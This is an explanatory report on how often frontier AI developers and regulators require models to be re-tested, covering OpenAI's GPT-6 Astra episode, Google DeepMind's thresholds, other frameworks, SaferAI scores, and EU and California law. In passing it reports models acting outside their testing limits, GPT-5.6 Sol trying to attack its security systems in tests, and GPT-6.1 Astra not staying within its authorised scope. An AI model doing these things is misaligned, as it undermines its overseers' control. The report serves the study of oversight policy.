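OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced version 2, explains that advances in reasoning allow the company to improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers can make them much better with comparatively little training. If improvements arrive every few weeks, a company can't run laboratory studies and expert red-teaming on each one, so it needs tests that a computer can run and mark.

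The same development weakens the doubling rule, because effective compute is a poor measure of improvements made after the main training run. This is probably the best argument for dropping the rule, though OpenAI does not make it.

Still, none of this explains why the automated tests have no schedule. They take few resources to run, and OpenAI built them to keep up with frequent updates. It could have promised to run them on every update or once a month, and to carry out a deep dive at least twice a year regardless of the scores.

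Although the rule is vague, OpenAI does test models at release. In April 2025 it listed six models and products for which it had published results under the framework, including o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, and promised to keep publishing results with each frontier release. These results give little idea of how often the company tests between releases.

### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

GPT-6 Astra has been the framework's hardest test so far. In several incidents during 2026, OpenAI's models acted outside the limits on their testing, training or internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in one case, its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured the behavior. Because of these incidents, OpenAI had already begun to tighten its controls when it received the results for Astra.

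**7 August.** Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI, after internal evaluations, could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It acted because its tests could no longer show that the model was below the Critical threshold, although they had not shown that the model was above it. This is the cautious way to treat an unclear result. The evidence was strong enough to act on by this date, but Astra may have had the capabilities several checkpoints earlier.

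On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In the meantime, OpenAI did smaller runs and evaluated the results to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend and responds to human oversight.

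This is in effect a stage review during training. Small runs are cheaper and easier to stop, and they can expose a flaw in the training environment before a large run magnifies its effects. But they are weaker evidence of how the large run will turn out, because some behaviour may appear only after much more training. A developer that relies on small runs therefore also needs to test checkpoints from the large one.

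On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It gives the state of these protections as the condition for restarting and doesn't mention a score that the model had to stay below. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. It also judged the safeguards good enough to release the model, with its most advanced cyber capabilities limited at first to a group of testers.

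The evidence for this designation shows how the two tiers of testing work together. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how much more a model can do, and OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the problems in training. It therefore built a new set of problems from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had disclosed.

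Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks, which comes close to the definition of Critical. OpenAI could not have learned this from ExploitBench alone, however often it repeated the test, so a schedule has to include updating the tests as well as rerunning them.

The designation came 25 days after the first warning. This is close to the month or so that Anthropic used to allow for a full set of tests and the decision that followed. The large run restarted on day 21, four days before OpenAI announced its conclusion.

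It is debatable whether that order of events complied with version 2 of the framework, which requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work throughout August under stricter controls, so a strict reader could object that development never fully halted. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found the model to be Critical and that it put new requirements in place before the large run resumed. Version 2 does not settle the dispute because it sets no deadline for reaching a finding once OpenAI "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical.

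OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September it was still using version 2's definition of Critical. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only that February, so it had to deal with two thresholds in about seven months under a framework reviewed yearly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and updates that get worse

OpenAI later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites this as a case in which the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

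OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for that quality. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model to date and supported the claim with tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

Behaviour can therefore change completely from one model to the next, and the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it can change for the worse. Proving a regression would require results from the same tests on both versions, but the decision to withhold the model still counts against the assumption that an update is at least as safe as its parent. Version 2 focuses mostly on whether an update has become more capable. A model could become more willing to ignore its instructions without scoring higher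 on any test of dangerous capability, and a trigger based only on capability would not require that model to be tested again.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI has responded by asking for more evidence earlier. Its November post says it has introduced *safety cases* and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. The format is useful because the developer has to show why a model is safe, and a missing or outdated test leaves a visible gap in the argument.

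The post divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

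Reviews at each stage add most to version 2 when a model moves from research to internal use, because version 2 covered internal agents only if they substantially extended what models could do. The risk also changes most abruptly at this point. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, notes that employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. OpenAI relies mainly on containment while the model is in the sandbox. Once staff use it, safety depends more on how the model behaves, so the evidence about its behaviour has to be ready by then.

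However, neither the stage reviews nor the safety cases, as OpenAI describes them, set a fixed interval for testing, such as every month or every doubling of compute. Suppose a reinforcement learning run lasts four months and quadruples a model's effective compute. The 2023 rule would have required two rounds of tests by the end of the run. A review when the model leaves the research stage requires one, and if OpenAI extends the run by another four months, that review also happens four months later. The demand for evidence "throughout training" should fill some of this gap, but it does not specify how often staff must collect the evidence.

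The gap is even wider after release, because a released model has no later stage to enter and an elicitation gain does not trigger a review. Version 2 covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers a model, and in it OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". The monthly reports of 2023 at least gave someone a regular occasion to ask whether a model needed to be tested again.

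OpenAI watches its models more or less continuously. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and it has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the research sandboxes. This can catch a model doing something forbidden, but it is much less informative about dangerous abilities the model has not used, which capability tests are meant to detect.

A fixed testing schedule would also have been hard to keep in 2026. According to IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September. Any test due during the pause would have had to wait until OpenAI considered it safe to run. A fixed schedule needs an exception for such cases that sets a new date for the test.

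### The promised new framework

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further to bring together its new safeguards across training and deployment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the rewrite was under way and that much of the existing document dated from 2023.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. It still rates models in the old terms. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model for security work that OpenAI rated Critical on 5 November, up from High for its predecessor. This is consistent with version 2 remaining in force, though a new version could keep the same labels. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices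 fit new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

For now, the stage reviews are described only in a blog post. A company can change its practice more easily than a framework with version numbers and a change log, and outsiders have less to compare the change with. If the new version of the framework includes the reviews, it could also specify how often OpenAI tests checkpoints within a training run.

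### What checkpoints the outside assessors can see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Under the general terms quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints, "based on what each evaluation needs".

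The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for each organisation, which differ considerably:

| Assessor | Subject | Access to models and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, and selected training checkpoints |
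| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Samples of relevant checkpoints from that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Selected public and unreleased models; the quoted terms name no training checkpoints |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | The quoted terms name no checkpoints |

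Goodfire can hardly monitor a training run without seeing the model at several points, so its access may be wider than the quoted terms suggest.

METR's assessment is the most relevant to the timing of tests. METR can use checkpoints from different points in one training run to look for when a bad behaviour first appeared, and compare that with when OpenAI ran its own tests. Suppose the behaviour is absent at the third of ten checkpoints and present at the fourth, and OpenAI tested at the second and the ninth. The problem would then have gone unnoticed for about half the run. A few such measurements would be a better basis for choosing a testing interval than the round numbers in the frameworks.

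If the sampled checkpoints are far apart, METR will know only that a change happened somewhere between two of them. The agreement covers a single training run and concerns misaligned behaviour. None of the four assessments is a full set of tests for biological weapons or cyberattack capabilities.

They are also temporary. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI intends further assessments later, but the current agreements don't set a regular schedule for them.

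Critics had expected more after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages. As she understands it, only two of the four can really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

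Conversations with staff would especially help assessors establish when tests were run. Assessors can use a checkpoint to study a model's abilities, but only the people who ran the tests can explain who tested the model, when, and why a test was delayed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor might find a dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, but nobody in this first phase is responsible for checking whether OpenAI ran its tests when it should have.

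## Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind originally set a fixed interval for repeat tests and later dropped it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Four other developers (Microsoft, Naver, Magic and G42) still had an interval in their frameworks at the end of 2025.

### How Google DeepMind's rule changed

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Stelling and colleagues record that it set fixed intervals for evaluations, which Google later replaced with "regular" evaluations. Google appears to have originally aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's first policy had a similar pair of rules, but with a fourfold rise in compute.

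Version 2.0 followed in February 2025 and version 3.0 in September. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments became vaguer between the two versions. Version 2.0 included a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example for one AI research threshold. In version 3.0, progress only had to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This also affects timing, because testers can't judge how soon a model will reach a threshold without a number.

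Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Google also had to assess later versions that had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This duty ended when Google retired the model or released a more capable one.

### The rule in version 3.1

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. It uses the name *critical capability assessment* for what other developers call a comprehensive evaluation. Google conducts one "prior to the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". For a later version of the same model, it requires another only if two conditions hold:

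- the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance"
- Google believes that the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks

The second condition is new as a formal requirement. Suppose an update is much better at programming, but Google's case for releasing the model rests on strong safeguards against hacking. Google can now decide that the case still holds and release the update without another full assessment. This may change little in practice, because version 3.0 already let Google DeepMind skip steps where an earlier assessment was still appropriate. In both versions, staff have to judge whether the old argument still holds before running the tests that would best answer that question.

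Version 3.1 is clearer about the baseline, comparing each new version of a Google DeepMind model with the last checkpoint that underwent a critical capability assessment. Small improvements therefore add up until they count as material. Under OpenAI's version 2, a model could improve gradually without any single step counting as material.

Google makes this comparison when a post-training run ends, using a light test it calls a *material capability change assessment*. Staff look at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may add shortened versions of the tests for specific dangers. If Google finishes a post-training run every month, it does more light tests under this rule than it would on a three-month schedule.

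However, a general benchmark may miss an increase in dangerous capabilities. For example, training on biology data could make a model more useful to someone making a weapon while barely changing its scores in mathematics or programming. The shortened danger tests would be more likely to detect this, but they are optional.

Google treats all versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A long series of reinforcement learning runs on one pretrained model could therefore produce a far more capable system that doesn't count as a new model. In that case, only the light test would lead to another full assessment.

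### Alert thresholds in place of a calendar

Google calls its tests for specific dangers *early warning evaluations*. They measure how close a model is to a *critical capability level* (CCL), a capability threshold at which severe harm becomes a concern. Google DeepMind also sets an *alert threshold* below each CCL. A model that reaches the alert threshold could reach the CCL before its next full assessment.

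The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, the alert threshold is 65, and scores rise by 3 points a month. A model just below the alert threshold could then become dangerous in about five months:

(80 − 65) ÷ 3 = 5

If scores start to rise by 5 points a month, the same buffer lasts only three months. Google can test again within three months, or lower the alert threshold to 55 and keep the five-month gap between tests. The framework allows both responses "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate".

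This schedule has an advantage over a fixed interval because it can adapt to the speed of progress. But Google doesn't publish the size of its buffers or the longest gap it expects between assessments. An alert threshold of 65 is safe if the next assessment comes in four months but not if it comes in eight, so outsiders can't tell whether Google has set its thresholds correctly. The glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than CCLs. A small margin would call for frequent tests, yet Google says only that it "may" run them more often.

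When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind studies how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it might add further capability assessments for a model still far from the CCL. In version 3.1, it instead mentions updating the alert threshold. Updating the threshold is reasonable if the test turns out to overestimate what a model can do, but it also means that an alert can lead to a higher threshold instead of closer observation.

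Google deals with elicitation gain mainly when it tests a model. Testers try to predict and use the scaffolding, computing time and other aids that people are likely to combine with the model later, but people outside the company may find a method that the testers did not expect. The rule for later versions would not then require Google to retest an unchanged model, because the model has had no new post-training run. Google would have to learn of the gain from incidents, outside evaluations or its monitoring of released models, and then decide to test again.

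### Models used inside Google

Google must complete the first full assessment before releasing a model externally, except for small releases to trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It has no such deadline before its own staff start using a model. Google promises to run its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, so it may well test earlier.

Stricter rules apply to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. Once a model has reached a relevant threshold, Google DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before allowing such a use. Google DeepMind needs some form of assessment to know that the threshold has been reached, but the framework doesn't specify when to do it.

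For AI research, Google can also use evidence from its own work. If its researchers suddenly start making much faster progress, that may be more informative than a benchmark, but this evidence comes late. Google defines the lower of its two CCLs for AI research as a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially. A model meets that definition only after the acceleration has happened, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold.

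Version 3.1 also introduced *tracked capability levels*, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. One applies to models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. For these models, Google promises "periodic" assessments of the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk internal use. This is the closest the framework comes to a regular testing schedule, but Google does not say how often the assessments will happen.

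### What the other nine frameworks contain

METR's December 2025 survey of common elements in twelve safety frameworks found that three, those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, had nothing on the timing of tests. It also found that all twelve covered how the developer would update the document, but only seven covered how to draw out a model's full capabilities.

The table shows the nine frameworks not yet discussed, as they stood at the end of 2025. It draws on METR's survey and the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. The last column includes both further training and better tools or scaffolding.

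| Developer | Framework at the end of 2025 | Fixed interval | Trigger or stage review | Updates and elicitation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | At least every six months, for the light test | Deeper assessment if the light test gives reason | Six-monthly test covers fine-tuning and tools |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | None | Before deployment and before major updates | Major updates only; no allowance for elicitation gain |
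| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | None | New tests if experts identify new threats | Partly addressed |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | None | None | Not addressed |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | None | None | Barely mentioned |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Every three months | Sixfold rise in performance | Not addressed |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Every three months | Detailed tests must exist before it deploys frontier coding models | Not addressed |
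| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Six months, for internal reports of results | Further tests unless public benchmarks place the model clearly below the threshold | Not addressed |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | None | None | Not addressed |

Microsoft's rule is the only one of the nine that sets an interval specifically to catch improvements made after training. Stelling and colleagues quote its purpose as "to assess progress in post-training capability enhancements, including fine-tuning and tooling". Under this rule, Microsoft must retest even a model it hasn't altered, because outsiders may have developed better tools since the last test. But if the light test uses last year's scaffolding, it won't measure what the model can do with newer scaffolding.

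Naver's combination of a three-month interval and a sixfold rise in performance resembles the one that Google DeepMind appears to have started with. The effect of the sixfold threshold depends on how Naver measures performance. If it uses a test score, a model that already answers more than one question in six correctly can never reach the threshold, because it would have to score above 100%. Only the three-month interval would then trigger new tests. If Naver measures computing power instead, the threshold works much like Anthropic's old fourfold rule.

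Magic, a developer of coding models, and Naver promised the most frequent tests. They are also the only two developers in METR's survey that covered timing but not elicitation, so both could meet their three-month deadlines with tests that greatly understate what their models can do. Magic also put off developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities, promising only to do so before deploying frontier coding models, so its quarterly testing could begin with simpler benchmarks.

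G42 also promised annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. An auditor could therefore check whether the test results in G42's six-monthly reports were new.

### How the schedules scored

At SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, Lily Stelling and her co-authors scored the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

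Three of the criteria relate directly to repeat tests. They cover how often a company tests, whether it accounts for improvements after training, and whether its elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers.

| Developer | Overall | Evaluation frequency | Improvements after training | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 25% | 90% |
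| G42 | 24% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To score high on frequency, a company has to promise regular tests with the best available elicitation, schedule them by both elapsed time and growth in compute, and give clear reasons for that schedule. Anthropic's 100% is the only perfect score in the study.

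To score high on improvements after training, a company has to explain how its tests account for them or how large a safety margin it keeps for them. It should base that margin on a forecast drawn from the speed of past improvements. Stelling and colleagues also want the margin to reflect the type of model, because reasoning models can often gain ability just from more computing time per answer. No company scored above 50%.

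The columns need to be read together because a company can do well in one and badly in the other. OpenAI described elicitation better than any other company but set no interval, while Naver set a short interval but didn't cover elicitation. Only Microsoft and Anthropic scored at least 75% on both, and Anthropic was scored before it dropped the interval from its policy. If Microsoft's text has not changed, its framework is now the only one of the twelve that does well on both.

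The overall score says almost nothing about a company's test schedule. Frequency makes up 25% of the criteria on monitoring capabilities. Those make up 40% of the criteria on continuous monitoring, which are half of the part on risk treatment, itself a quarter of the total:

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125

A perfect schedule therefore adds only 1.25 percentage points. Naver could score 90% on frequency and still finish second from last.

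### How far to trust the scores

Amazon received 0% for frequency, although its framework discusses when to test. Stelling and colleagues quote its promise of evaluations "on an ongoing basis, including during training and prior to deployment". Amazon also promised to test deployed models again "prior to any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". Stelling and colleagues object that neither promise specifies a frequency.

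The objection is fair, since "ongoing" could mean testing once a year or once a week. But on the study's scale, 0% means that a framework doesn't mention the subject and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it, so Amazon's wording seems to deserve at least the 10% that Google DeepMind received for a similar rule. METR counted Amazon among the nine developers that covered timing.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve judgement. One researcher made the first assessment of most criteria, a second assessed governance, and two more reviewed all the results. Some inconsistencies remain. For example, in their summary they describe Meta as the only company that monitors risks beyond the capabilities of its own models, but their table gives Google DeepMind a higher score than Meta on that point. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third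 overall. Readers can check the reasoning because the researchers published a quotation and an explanation for each score, or noted that they found no relevant text.

The scores are based on documents, so they can overstate or understate what companies do in practice. As an example of poor follow-through, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores also reflect whether a company describes a process, not whether the process works, so a company that schedules bad tests every three months can still score well on frequency.

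Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has replaced its framework since the study. Version 3.1 has a clearer baseline but still no set interval for retesting, so the change would probably raise Google's 10% only a little.

### Developers without a framework

Besides Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, METR lists four signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had published a summary of its existing AI governance but no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

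Stelling and colleagues note that two major Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. These companies may still test their models, but outsiders have no stated schedule to check them against.

The gap matters most for developers that publish model weights, as Alibaba and DeepSeek do. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can fine-tune the model and build better scaffolding around it, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Governments and other companies could still learn of a danger from a later test, but the developer couldn't add safeguards to the copies already in use. Tests before release therefore have to allow for years of possible improvements.

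## What the law requires in Europe and the United States

European rules come closest to setting a fixed interval for testing models again. A developer that follows the European Union's Code of Practice must update its risk report on its most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions. California law sets no interval for capability tests, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it. Each developer must therefore follow whatever test schedule its own framework sets.

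### Europe: light tests at points the developer chooses

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the risks, but sets no dates. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, quotes the European Commission's guidelines on timing. Under those guidelines, providers must assess risk continuously through a model's life, and may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model".

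The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter has two tiers, much like the developers' own frameworks.

The lower tier consists of light tests throughout the model's life. A developer must name the trigger points for these tests in its framework and justify them. The Code suggests defining them by, for example, time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer) or *affordances*, such as the tools a model can use. A developer could therefore choose to test every three months, at each doubling of compute or before more staff get access. Every signatory needs a schedule for light tests, but the Code doesn't specify how often developers must run them.

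The Code also exempts light tests from the quality standards that apply to full evaluations, including those on elicitation. This keeps light tests easy to run, but a light test with poor elicitation can miss the change it is supposed to detect.

The upper tier is a full risk assessment, in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses them with evaluations and other evidence, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. The developer must do this before putting a model on the European market, and again when certain changes undermine the assessment's conclusions.

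The Code lets developers reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a full risk assessment does not have to include a full new set of tests. Google DeepMind's framework also allows this reuse.

### What makes a developer update its report

The results go into a *Model Report* for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer explains there why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the reasoning. The Code gives five examples:

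- one of the conditions that the developer described in advance has come about
- the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances have changed materially, for instance through more post-training, new tools or more inference compute
- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
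- new developments cast doubt on the old evaluations, or evaluation methods have materially improved

The last example covers elicitation gain, which most company frameworks miss, so a developer may have to reassess a model that it hasn't touched.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed version to customers in Europe. For anything else, such as a newly discovered elicitation gain, the Code sets no fixed date, and the update is due within a reasonable time after the developer learns of the problem.

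### The six-month rule and its exceptions

A signatory must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. METR reads this as a duty to repeat the full assessment, not just to revise the document. The rule doesn't apply in three cases:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report
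- the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for each risk

The first exception is reasonable if new risk comes only from the developer. It is poorly suited to elicitation gain, because a developer can say that its model has not changed while people outside the company get steadily more out of it. The calendar rule may then not apply when it would be most useful, leaving only the duty to update within a reasonable time.

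The second avoids wasted work on a model that will soon no longer be the developer's most capable. But release plans can change. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release, and a developer that had skipped a report because it expected such a release would then be overdue.

A model counts as similarly safe or safer if it introduces no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and has no known feature that would make it riskier. Developers of such models can skip the six-monthly update and, as METR's template notes, don't have to give independent evaluators access. G42 uses a similar comparison to decide whether its models need further testing.

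This relief reduces the work of assessing smaller or cheaper versions of a model that has already been fully assessed. It relies heavily on the benchmarks. If the reference model already scores 98% on a biology test, a more dangerous model can also score 98%, and the comparison will show no difference. The third condition is meant to catch such cases, but it works only if the developer already knows or suspects that the models differ.

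### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. METR's list from late 2025 includes Mistral among the companies with no published framework. The Code requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to have a framework, but they have to publish a summary only where necessary. A company can therefore have a test schedule that is available to the AI Office but not to the public.

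Meta still has to comply with the AI Act and must show by other means that it does. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code, and its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is

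0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models into line that were already on the market before August 2025.

### Two documents written to fit the Code

METR wrote its template from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, basing it mostly on the Code and partly on California's law. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either and isn't what METR would recommend without legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves as the company's actual framework under California law and as the public summary of the one it needs in Europe.

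| | The Code | METR's template | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers for light tests | The developer sets and justifies them | Include each doubling of effective compute, the end of each post-training phase, and the point before wider access or new tools | May include the release of an updated model, or reason to suspect a material change in risk |
| Every six months | Updated report | Full assessment | Decision on whether to update the report |
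| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | Same as the Code | No material change in capabilities |
| Exception for a coming successor | The developer will market it in less than a month | Same as the Code | OpenAI plans to release it in less than a month |

METR's triggers would require frequent testing. They combine the doubling rule that OpenAI dropped in 2025 with several tests tied to events, including one before the model starts running significant internal operations. METR leaves a bracketed space for the developer to write the justification that the Code requires. A good justification would be hard to write, because the developer would need evidence about how much a model can change between two triggers.

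OpenAI commits to much less. It says it "may from time to time" run light tests. Both of its examples of when it might do so are events, and it gives no date or amount of compute. It doesn't explain why it chose those events. The document is only a summary for European purposes, so the version that the AI Office can read may contain more.

The exceptions for unchanged models also differ. Suppose an update makes a model more willing to exceed its instructions but no better at any dangerous task. The Code's first exception doesn't apply because the model's propensities have changed, so a report is due within six months of the last one. OpenAI's exception depends only on capabilities, so the company could skip that report. OpenAI does promise an update whenever it has grounds to think that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. This might catch the same problem, but only if someone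 notices it.

The document covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It counts a risk as severe if one incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It therefore applies to much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but its commitment to test models before problems appear is less strict.

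### California: the developer's own framework becomes binding

California's Senate Bill 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. A developer that spends 0.8 × 10^26 operations on pretraining and 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model:

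0.8 × 10^26 + 0.3 × 10^26 = 1.1 × 10^26

Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company, and how it judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new public report. The law doesn't prescribe how to do these things, but it requires the developer to review the framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

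Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers decide in their frameworks how much reinforcement learning makes a modification substantial. OpenAI's document doesn't define this for California. Its rules on updating reports cover only models subject to the EU Act, although OpenAI may well apply them in both places when it sells the same model in each.

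SB 53 also covers models that developers use only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it has reported to California's Office of Emergency Services, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Unlike Anthropic's Risk Reports, these summaries are not public. The word "any" limits how much the requirement can lead to new testing, because a developer that has made no new assessment has nothing new to summarise.

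### The price of a precise promise

If a large developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. When Anthropic finished its tests three days late in 2024, it violated only its own policy, but a developer that missed such a deadline in its California framework today would be breaking the law.

The penalty also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to test every three months is easier to break than a promise to test "from time to time." A minimum testing frequency in the statute would remove that advantage, since the deadline would apply whatever a developer wrote in its own document.

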